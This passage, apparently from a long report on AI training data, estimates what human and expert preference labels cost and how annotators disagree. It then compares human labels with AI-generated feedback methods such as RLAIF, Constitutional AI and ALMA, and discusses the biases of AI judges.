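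If the companies in Zhu and Kang's total also spent about 10% to 23% of their research computing on final runs, human data would have cost 0.3 to 0.7 times as much as all that computing. The claim in their title would then be false by this measure. The three companies may not be typical, and the estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on how much it spent training one video model. But Scale and Surge's combined 2024 revenue of about $1.9 billion was less than 40% of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

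Zhu and Kang also state that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't describe the market as a whole. If the total for 2024 was around $1.9 billion, the total for 2023 would have been about $21 million, which is hard to believe for an industry that already included Scale and Surge. They attribute most of the figure to Mercor's extraordinary growth, so it may be closer to an average of the companies' growth rates than to the growth of their combined sales.

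Zhu and Kang's two case studies have a different weakness, which is that both assume human labelling would cost $100 an example. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, and the computing cost about $500,000. At $100 each, labelling those examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. For a smaller project, SkyRL-SQL, the same assumption gives $60,000 for 600 annotations, against $360 for computing. Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computing at $10 each. For MiniMax, this would be true at any price above about $3.60 an example.

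It is unclear whether MiniMax bought any labels. It describes its examples as carefully selected, which may mean that it picked existing problems with known answers. Zhu and Kang allow that another model might have supplied some of the examples. The $14 million is therefore an estimate of what it would cost to replace the data with human work. MiniMax spent about ten times that amount, $141 million, on research computing in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu.

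OpenAI's 2024 costs allow a cleaner comparison, within one company and one year. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* summarised financial documents that The Information had obtained in October 2024. The documents put OpenAI's data costs at $500 million that year. This is nearly the cost of the final training runs in Denain and Wu's estimate, and a tenth of the cost of OpenAI's research computing. The $500 million may include payments to publishers for the right to train on their articles, in which case annotation cost less.

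The same documents forecast that data costs would fall to $200 million a year. Weinberg (2024), in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, reported the projections on 9 October 2024, before most of the boom in expert data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* later presented the forecast as news and still described the $500 million as spending for "this year". Because the forecast is so old, it is poor evidence that OpenAI's data costs are falling now. TIME's figure of $1 billion per laboratory suggests that costs have risen, and OpenAI was still one of Mercor's top customers in 2026, but neither fact proves that OpenAI's own costs rose.

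| Estimate | What it counts | What it can fairly be set against |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang: 3.1 times compute, 2024 | Suppliers' revenue against six final training runs | No other figure here, because the two halves differ in scope |
| The Decoder: $500 million, 2024 | OpenAI's data costs, possibly with licences | OpenAI's research computing |
| Denain and Wu: $5 billion, 2024 | OpenAI's research computing, including final runs | OpenAI's data costs |
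| Lu: about $1 billion, 2025 | Human-made data at one leading laboratory | OpenAI's data costs a year earlier, with care |
| *Feeding the machine*: over $10 billion, 2025 | Laboratories' total spending on training data | DePue's total, after adding in-house work |
| DePue: $7 billion a year, mid-2026 | Payments to vendors | The sum of suppliers' revenues |

Even the higher figures look affordable for the largest laboratories. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot, so $1 billion of human data would have taken about 8% of it. Fortune (2025) reports that the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 to 2030, or about $25 billion a year on average. That spending covers running ChatGPT for its users as well as research, but $1 billion for annotation is modest by comparison. A university group would find even a single $500,000 order much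 harder to afford.

### Do expert labels drive progress?

DePue thinks expert annotation limits AI progress even if it is a small share of the budget. He argues that a dataset becomes more valuable as models improve, because an expensive dataset that raises performance by one percentage point may turn a system that does 99% of a job into one that does all of it. Daniel Kang, co-author of the 3.1 estimate, told The Verge that he expects high-quality human data in each field to be the main bottleneck for AI.

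The opposing argument is that laboratories could buy far fewer expert labels and lose little. In one version, a company that limited its spending on individual expert-made examples to about $100 million a year would slow AI progress by less than a quarter. This is a judgement without experimental evidence, but there are several reasons to take it seriously.

Much of what people call data work is research. A researcher who designs a better filter for web text improves billions of words without reading most of them or knowing much about their subjects. That researcher's salary is a research expense, even though the result is a dataset. AI systems are also getting better at producing and checking training examples, so better data does not have to take more hours of human labour. A good deal of labelling calls for sound general judgement, which many people have even when the model can answer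 more questions about the subject than they can.

The diminishing returns to comparisons partly support this view. If a laboratory cut its spending from $1 billion to $100 million and bought a tenth as many labels, its data would halve a little more than three times. On the curve that Stiennon and colleagues measured for summaries, that would lower the reward model's accuracy by less than four percentage points. However, their annotators were judging summaries of Reddit posts, and the same curve may not hold for tax law.

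People disagree most sharply about whether skill transfers between fields. If a model that learns from labels in one subject also improves in others, a lab needs experts in only a few subjects. Those who doubt the importance of expert labels point to mathematics and cybersecurity, where Anthropic's models keep improving although the company doesn't seem to hire large numbers of specialists to label data. DePue uses the same two fields to argue the opposite, attributing OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to deliberate collection of data and training tasks in those areas.

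Anthropic's hiring is weak evidence here, because laboratories buy so much through suppliers. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge, which sells to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A laboratory could therefore have many mathematicians working on its data without employing any. On the other side, Foody has a financial interest in his claim that reinforcement learning generalises only a short way, because he makes his living selling data for each new field.

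A laboratory could settle much of this by training the same model twice, once with the expert labels for a particular field and once without them, and comparing the two versions on work from that field. The leading laboratories may well have run such tests before ordering labels, but they closely guard the details of their training.

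## Why a useful label costs more as the model improves

A developer who knows an expert's hourly rate still doesn't know the price of a usable label, which is a judgement that is correct often enough, and on a pair of answers different enough, to teach the model something. The developer also pays for the time each judgement takes, for further opinions when one isn't reliable enough, and for pairs that turn out to have nothing to teach. A short formula combines these costs:

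$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{w \times t \times k}{q}$$

Here w is hourly pay, t is hours per judgement, k is the number of independent judgements needed to reach a chosen accuracy, and q is the share of pairs with a difference worth labelling. If one pair in five has such a difference, annotators must judge five pairs to produce one usable label.

The table compares two invented cases. Each annotator is right 80% of the time in the first and 65% in the second. In both cases, each pair gets enough judgements for the majority to be right about 90% of the time, if the annotators make their mistakes independently.

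| | Everyday question, weak model | Professional task, model near expert level | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay (w) | $20 | $125 | 6.25 times |
| Time per judgement (t) | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 times |
| Judgements per pair (k) | 3 | 17 | 5.7 times |
| Share of useful pairs (q) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 times as many pairs |
| Working time per usable label | 30 minutes | 85 hours | 170 times |
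| Cost per usable label | $10 | About $10,600 | About 1,060 times |

Most of the rise in cost comes from working time, which grows from half an hour to more than two working weeks. Higher pay accounts for only about a sixfold increase. Even if the experts were paid $20 an hour, the label would still cost $1,700.

### Fewer people qualify, and they need longer

Giving cheaper annotators more time seems to be a poor substitute for paying $125 an hour when the scientific questions are hard. The evidence comes from GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields spent an average of more than half an hour on each question, with unrestricted web access. They got 34% right, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.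 People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after excluding questions that they later recognised as flawed. The question writers tried to defeat web searches, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary professional work.

A developer may reject most of the professionals who apply. To write tasks for *GDPval*, OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants. It required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14.

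The increase in time is at least as large as the table assumes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long answers about a document such as a news article or a set of Yelp reviews. A comparison took about seven minutes (419 seconds) on average. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task, nearly 16 times as long. OpenAI estimated the cost at $86 from median wages for each occupation, but warned that people this experienced probably earn more. At Mercor's average rate of $110 an hour, the same work would cost about $200.

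Graders spend some of that time reading the request and its reference files, which they need to do only once per task. A developer can therefore save money by asking the same person to grade several answers to one task.

Better answers should also take longer to check, although GDPval's published averages don't separate grading times by model. If a weak model's financial forecast leaves out a year, the grader can reject it within minutes. If a strong model's only mistake is one wrong exchange rate in a large spreadsheet, the grader may have to rebuild much of the calculation to find it. If there is no mistake, the grader has to check everything to confirm that.

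### Experts disagree most about close answers

The number of judgements needed rises steeply as each expert gets closer to guessing. If every expert is right with probability p, and all of them make mistakes independently, the number of votes needed for a 90% accurate majority is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{0.41}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

The approximation works best when p is not far above one half. Halving an expert's advantage over a coin toss therefore quadruples the number of votes:

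| One expert's accuracy | Votes for a 90% accurate majority | Information in one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.28 bits |
| 70% | 9 | 0.12 bits |
| 65% | 17 | 0.07 bits |
| 60% | About 40 | 0.03 bits |
| 55% | About 160 | 0.007 bits |

GDPval's results suggest that 17 votes is too many for the tasks and models it tested. Its graders agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement. If we ignore ties and assume one answer in each pair is really better, that rate implies each grader is right about 82% of the time, so three votes would be enough. But agreement was highest on the work of weaker models, which graders could more easily tell apart from a professional's. When other experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work better about 23% of the time.

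HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, provides more detailed evidence. Physicians judged whether an answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that they split on 22.5% of cases. This is less reassuring than it may sound, because 77% of all the judgements were "met", and two physicians who ticked "met" at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time.

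Physicians disagreed on fewer than 2% of cases when nearly all the judgements of an answer were favourable, and on 38.5% when fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a split between physicians pulls an answer's score towards the middle. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers measured an answer's quality without the case in question.

Borgohain and Mariathas also cite studies of pathologists reading breast biopsies. Their diagnoses agreed 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding between healthy tissue and cancer. When a pathologist saw the same atypia slide twice, the two diagnoses matched 53% of the time.

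Replacing a few bad annotators would barely reduce this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading habits, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Clearer questions look more promising. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% when physicians had judged it to contain no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would remove only part of it.

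Individual accuracy can be even lower than in the worked case. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts with doctoral-level training checked claims in reports written by AI systems. They had chosen the research questions themselves, in fields where each had published, and their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They were right on 60.8% of the claims with established answers. If that figure held for comparisons, a reliable majority would need more than 30 votes, and a narrow specialty may not contain that many people willing to do the work. *DeepFact* calls asking several experts about each claim impractical because expertise is too fragmented.

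A developer doesn't always need a 90% accurate label, however. A reward model can learn from single votes on many different pairs, because the errors partly cancel out across the dataset. Information theory gives a milder estimate of the extra cost. A vote between two equally likely outcomes that is right with probability p carries

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits of information. This comes to 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and 0.07 at 65%, so a developer needs about 4.2 times as many votes to get the same amount of information. The number of judgements per pair in the worked case had risen 5.7 times.

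Votes also provide more information when each one goes to a different pair. Seventeen votes on 17 useful pairs carry about 1.1 bits in total, while 17 votes combined into one 90% accurate label carry about 0.5. Spreading the votes therefore roughly halves the cost of a given amount of information near expert level. But it also lowers the cost at everyday level, so the same information is still about 790 times as expensive near expert level.

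### Most prompts no longer expose a fault

Annotators can't learn which answer is correct from a pair in which both are. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and writes two independent answers. The probability that exactly one is correct is

$$q = 2p(1-p)$$

When a model is right half the time, half of its answer pairs are useful, meaning that exactly one answer is right. At 89% accuracy, the share falls to 20%, as in the worked case. At GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, it would be less than 5%, so a mathematician would have to judge about 21 pairs to find a useful one. The true share is usually lower, because a model tends to get some questions right every time and others wrong every time. Two correct answers can still differ in clarity or tone, but judging that difference may not require a mathematician.

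A developer can raise q by choosing prompts that the model gets right about half the time, but somebody has to write them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide search for questions that the best models of the time could not answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. After expert review, 2,500 questions were included in the test, or about one for every 28 attempts.

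The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 per accepted question. The questions would cost more on the open market, because contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. Most of the nearly 1,000 contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The strongest models tested scored only 8% to 13% on the finished exam, but a question that the models of early 2025 could not answer may be much too easy now.

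Hard questions can quickly lose their value as models improve. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that research mathematicians took months to write FrontierMath's few hundred problems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% on the hardest tier in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it nine months later. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the correction is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

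Question writers now often need to test their drafts against models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions in Europe, used a "Difficulty Gate". Experts wrote each question together with a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. They could keep the question only if models met no more than 60% of the checklist on average over five attempts. If the models did better, the expert had to revise the question or start again. The formula has no separate term for this writing time, so a developer who buys fresh prompts has to add it to the cost.

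Making questions longer or more complicated doesn't reliably solve the problem. Marro and colleagues argue that this often adds ambiguity faster than genuine difficulty. They also point out that someone who can't answer a question may not be able to tell whether it is hard, badly worded or impossible.

As a model improves, a growing share of its apparent failures may come from flawed questions. Suppose 2% of the questions have wrong answer keys and the model answers 98% of the rest correctly. About half of the answers marked wrong will then be correct.

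The developers of Beam, a model trained to answer questions using web searches, filtered out bad questions by comparing a strong model with a weak one. They kept a question if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher, or if the weak model never solved it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). When the weak model did better, the question often had a fault, such as a plausible but incorrect answer. This screening uses computation instead of expert time, but it requires an answer key. Without one, software can discard pairs whose final numbers match, but it can't easily tell whether two different legal opinions are equally good.

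Stopping a vote early reduces the cost of a usable label only modestly. Suppose the developer in the second worked case ends the voting on each pair as soon as one answer leads by four votes. Pairs with a real difference would need about 11 votes on average instead of 17, and the majority would be right 92% of the time. But four out of five pairs have no real difference. On those, experts forced to choose would split evenly, and one answer would take an average of 16 votes to gain a four-vote lead by luck. The cost per usable label would therefore fall only from $10,600 to about $9,400. Allowing experts to declare a tie would save more, if they could recognise one.

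### How the estimate changes with better assumptions

GDPval supports a lower estimate than the worked case. At $110 an hour, with 109 minutes per judgement, three votes and the same q of 0.2, a usable label costs about $3,000. The laboratory would pay more, because the supplier takes a share. The value of q is still an assumption, and a stronger model could make the experts' task harder. Even so, $3,000 is 300 times the cost of the everyday label, which suggests that the cost can increase greatly even without 17 votes.

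All these figures assume that experts make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 15% of pairs depend on a claim that most of the profession wrongly believes, and only one expert in ten chooses the right answer on those pairs. If experts are right about 75% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 65%. But a majority vote of 17 experts would be right on only about 84% of pairs, and no number of votes could raise that above 85%. The developer would spend $10,600 on each usable label without reaching the accuracy it wanted.

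The best evidence that experts correct one another comes from chemistry. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 multiple-choice questions and were right 73.3% of the time on average. Yet at least five of the eight chose the correct answer on 94.0% of the questions. If each chemist had independently had a 73.3% chance of being right on every question, this would have happened on only about 86%. The difference may be because the chemists specialised in different areas and so seldom had the same gaps in their knowledge. When two or three chemists missed a question, they chose different wrong answers 77.5% of the time.

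This is encouraging for a developer who hires a varied panel, but the questions came from published papers and had answers that other chemists could work out. Such a test would not reveal a mistaken belief held by the whole field, because the panel would share the paper's error.

Checking work can cost less than producing it. In GDPval, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, at a cost of $361, compared with 109 minutes and $86 to grade one. This difference is already included in the formula, because t is the checking time. The saving also shrinks with each extra vote. Three graders would spend 327 minutes on one pair, and four would spend 436, more than a professional took to do the task.

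Whether thousands of dollars is too much to pay for a label depends on what the label is worth. DePue argues that datasets become more valuable as models improve, and cites the growing revenues of data suppliers even as they move towards rarer expertise. Those growing sales show that laboratories expect the data to be worth its price, but the laboratories could be wrong.

A thousand labels at $10,600 each would cost $10.6 million, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A hundred thousand would cost more than $1 billion, about as much as a leading laboratory reportedly spent on all its human-made data in a year. At $3,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 330,000 labels. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, so a leading laboratory could afford a dataset of that size at either price. It would also have to keep buying new labels, because comparisons lose value as the policy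 changes.

Developers may be able to get more out of each judgement. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose between two answers, highlight passages they liked or disliked in each, and give their reasons. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than a simple comparison. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the versions before and after each change formed a new pair. One annotation session could provide about ten pairs on average.

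Annotators preferred the model trained on these edits to one trained on ordinary comparisons, with Elo ratings of 1,634 and 1,465. The researchers warn against counting all pairs as equally useful, and they tested only an 8-billion-parameter model with four human judges and 40 prompts. The result still matters for expert work because an expert who has spent an hour finding a mistake can report where it is in another minute, and a bare preference doesn't include that information. But the method requires a model that can correct the mistake once someone points it out, and it doesn't shorten the hour of checking.

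### When no price buys a correct label

When the model is near expert level, the people who judge its answers are still right more often than chance, so more votes, longer checks or better-qualified annotators can produce a reliable label. The developer has to decide whether that label is worth the money. When the model is above expert level, the judges may no longer be right more often than chance. In the formula for k, the number of votes needed grows without limit as p falls to 0.5. If experts choose the wrong answer more than half the time, perhaps because it fits what they learned and the correct one doesn't, extra votes make a wrong majority more likely.

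A label becomes unobtainable when the best available people, with as much time and discussion as they can use, still can't tell which answer is right. A model can beat an individual expert before that point. A system that answered 90% of *ChemExplain*'s questions correctly would be well above the chemists' average of 73.3%, but the panel of eight could still correct many of its mistakes. Similarly, if Mercor's junior accountants can't mark Claude Opus 5's work but a senior accountant can, the label is more expensive but still obtainable.

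A developer could check whether spending more would improve its labels by testing annotators on problems whose answers it already knows. If their accuracy rises when they get two hours instead of one, or when they work with a colleague, the main problem is still price. If it stays near chance whatever the developer pays for, a larger budget is unlikely to help. Agreement between annotators is a poor guide on its own, because experts who share a mistaken belief will agree. The test is also less useful for the hardest problems, where the developer needs it most, because a problem beyond every expert rarely has a known answer.

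Marro and colleagues describe a related problem in testing models. In what they call the "post-comprehension regime", people can no longer reliably write hard enough questions, supply or verify correct answers, or judge a whole solution. Tools raise this limit but don't remove it. For example, a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, can confirm that a proof satisfies a formal statement, but a person must still make sure that the statement expresses the original problem.

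People may still be able to judge a smaller claim when they can no longer judge the whole answer. A mathematician who can't verify a 50-page proof may be able to confirm that a proposed counterexample breaks one of its steps. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, language models challenged one another's answers to mathematical questions, and human judges settled only the disputes that a panel of other models couldn't decide unanimously. The models disputed 618 answers, and 44 of these disputes reached a person.

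This approach works best for finding mistakes. A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, and if the other answer in the pair is known to be right, the developer has a label. But if nobody finds an error in either answer, the developer knows only that both passed the checks it paid for, not which one to reward.

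## Replacing or rationing human labels

A developer who can't afford thousands of dollars per comparison can use AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing. The developer can also have people label only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong.

### How a model compares two answers

AI feedback uses a language model, called the judge, instead of a person to label the pairs, and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. As in RLHF, the policy writes two answers to a prompt. The developer gives the judge instructions, the prompt and both answers, and asks which answer is better. The instructions may be one question or a list of written principles. Developers often ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it chooses.

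Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, numbered the answers 1 and 2 and used the probability that the judge gave to each number as its next token. This produced a graded preference, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. Because judges tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If a judge gives answer A 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60% and A is preferred, but asking only once with A second would have favoured B.

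A reward model can learn from these percentages directly. If s is the judge's probability for A, and d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

$$L = -s \log \sigma(d) - (1-s) \log \sigma(-d)$$

With s = 0.6, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is also 0.6, which means a gap of about 0.41 points. Training stops widening the gap there, whereas a plain label of "A" would keep pushing the scores apart.

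Other researchers ask the judge many times, shuffling the order, and take the majority. Either way, the labels are then used to train a reward model or to train the policy directly with DPO. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with the judge, which rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. If the judge gives a probability of 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 6, the answer scores 7.1 before rescaling. This avoids a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but the judge has to score every answer the policy generates during training.

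### Written principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI feedback to make Anthropic's assistant harmless. They wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles and started from a model that earlier RLHF had made helpful to everyone, including people with harmful requests.

In one of their examples, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and then rewrite it. The new version warned the user that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers repeated this process for several rounds, each using a randomly chosen principle, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. That model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a judge chose between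 them according to one of the principles. The researchers mixed these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels alone. Some of that gain may reflect a change in what the researchers asked for. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, while the researchers told those who evaluated the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

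People still wrote the harmful prompts, supplied every helpfulness comparison and chose the principles, in what the researchers describe as a fairly ad hoc way. Harmlessness also suits the method unusually well because it is partly a question of values, and a developer can write down which values to apply. "Choose the answer with the correct dose" is just as easy to write, but it doesn't supply the pharmacological knowledge needed to judge the answers.

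Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, a direct comparison that *Constitutional AI* had left out. They used a large version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, to produce the AI labels, and a very small version as the policy. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% of the time for helpful conversation. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, not significantly different from those for AI labels. On harmful prompts, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

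The gap has widened since, at least for simple labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), each human judgement of whether a German TikTok comment was hostile to immigrants cost 8.3 cents, while each GPT-5.2 judgement cost about a tenth of a cent. Small classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. This was a classification task, not alignment training, and people still labelled the 1,200 comments used to evaluate the classifiers.

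The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* treats AI labels as a biased substitute for human ones and notes that many systems still use some human supervision to anchor quality.

### What a fixed budget buys

Comparing equal numbers of human and AI labels leaves out the main advantage of AI labels, their lower price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount on each. They trained three open base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on helpful conversation and on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on the pairs.

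For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model generated conversations and posts in the voices of randomly chosen characters, along with two final answers to each. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 then judged every pair 32 times in random order. The human comparisons came from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and Stiennon and colleagues' data for summaries.

Nearly all the money for synthetic data went to judging. Generating the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, and having the judge read each surviving pair 32 times cost $1,053. The researchers assumed a price of $1.30 per human comparison, which they derived from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons for helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

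| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a synthetic pair | 1.02 cents | 1.94 cents |
| Assumed price of a human pair | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Most of the gain from synthetic data | Within a few hundred dollars | Within $100 |
| Best human data, up to $1,000 | Close to the untrained model | Little gain, or a loss |
| Best human data at $13,000 | Above the synthetic peak for two of the three models | Below the synthetic peak for all three |

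The researchers measured quality by how often another language model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred a trained model's answer to a reference answer.

Buying more synthetic data could even make a model worse. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that pairs from one small generator and one judge soon add little that the model hasn't already learned.

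Human data kept improving the models for longer, but very slowly. Before any training, Qwen's summaries won 41% of the time. Training on 230 human pairs cut this to 20%, and the model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover. With 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%. Comparisons inferred from Reddit users' votes also came from people, but training on them left all three models worse than no training.

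In nearly every test, splitting the budget between human and synthetic data did worse than spending it all on the better of the two. Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that spending 90% of a helpfulness budget on human data still buys 14 synthetic pairs for every human one, so the researchers tested splits that spent 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with every mixture, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones.

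### Why this does not settle the expert case

All these win rates depend on an AI evaluator, which the researchers checked by labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, two of them agreed 80% of the time, and the evaluator agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, and the evaluator agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time. With so few comparisons, each figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, the evaluator seems to have been about as good as another person. It was not simply favouring longer answers, because models trained on synthetic helpfulness data wrote much shorter answers than those trained on HelpSteer3.

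The assumed price of $1.30 is a smaller problem. The conclusions held for any price from $1.00 to $1.60, and a higher price would have strengthened the case for synthetic data. HelpSteer3's annotators, who also had to explain each choice, probably cost more.

It is harder to say whether the result would hold if the human labelers were tax lawyers, but replacing them would save even more. If an AI label for a long professional answer cost a thousand times as much as one for a helpfulness pair did in this study, it would cost about $10, compared with roughly $3,000 for an expert label at GDPval's grading times.

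But there is much less reason to trust the judge when the model being trained is among the strongest or the task requires expertise. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, the judge had four times as many parameters as the models it helped to train, and the task was chat, where most people can tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one. A company training the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge. If the judge and the evaluator both miss the same error in a tax opinion, the win rate can rise while the advice gets worse. Banerjee and colleagues limit their conclusions to small open models and leave the strongest ones to future work.

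### When copying works better than judging

If a stronger model is available, having it write answers may be more useful than having it compare them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers had overestimated the benefit of AI feedback for this reason. Developers of open models often fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained them on comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The comparisons could raise win rates by more than ten percentage points, but fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better.

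When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing, and the same was true of Claude. The model that supplied the comparisons also evaluated the results, which should have favoured the models trained on its comparisons.

Part of the explanation may be that training on comparisons cannot promote an answer that appears in none of the pairs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with 100 possible answers ranked from worst to best. A strong model's answers cluster around 80th place and a weak model's around 40th. Comparing the weak model's answers with one another helps it improve, but copying the strong model would help it more, because it rarely writes anything near 80th place itself. Judging may also be no cheaper than writing, because the judge has to read both answers.

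Sharma and colleagues do not extend their argument to human comparisons. People asked to write thousands of demonstrations may produce worse answers than the ones they would pick in a comparison. The argument is also weaker for the developer of the strongest model, who has no better model to copy. AI feedback can then help only by picking out the best of the model's own answers. Sharma and colleagues thought this could work if the answers varied enough and the labels were good.

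Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) later tried something close to this at Meta in *ALMA*. They started with 5,000 demonstrations, 4,000 answers that people had scored from 0 to 10, and the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used the scores to train a version of the same model as the judge, and used no stronger model in the training. In each round, versions of the model wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, which the pretrained model had generated. The judge chose the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the chosen answers from every round so far.

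With ALMA, the model kept improving for ten rounds, whereas earlier methods typically stopped helping after about three. The final model averaged 8.22 in tests scored by GPT-4o, close to the 8.25 of Meta's official chat version, which used millions of human annotations. This shows that AI feedback can help without a stronger teacher. However, the model must write ten million answers per round, so ALMA replaces annotators' time with a great deal of computation.

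Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already had the knowledge it needed for these tests. If they are right, the method depends on what the model already knows, which limits its use for expert work. Choosing the best of 200 answers doesn't help if all 200 contain the same mistake, or if the judge can't recognise an answer that avoids it.

### Mistakes that more votes don't remove

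The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that AI judges, like human annotators, tend to prefer longer or better-formatted answers regardless of content. Judges may also favour their own writing. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used Claude to evaluate models trained on GPT-4o's labels in *RLTHF*, citing earlier research in which language models recognised and favoured text they had generated. A developer can reduce this bias by using a judge from a different model family.

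False beliefs that the judge shares with the policy are harder to remove, because more votes remove only random errors. The same is true of experts who all hold the same mistaken belief. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with its own majority 92% of the time on helpfulness, so most of its 32 votes were the same. If those votes rest on a false belief that the policy already holds, training on the labels will strengthen it.

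Having a model clean up its own training labels may not help either. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o mini, used it to filter and correct those labels, and repeated the process for five rounds without human input. Its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on Anthropic's conversations and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries.

The judge's instructions can also change its mistakes. When Hakimi and colleagues used a single question, GPT-5.2 marked 30% of comments as hostile. When they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, it marked 22%. Only the labels from the two separate questions trained better classifiers than human labels did, and the researchers needed human labels to make that comparison.

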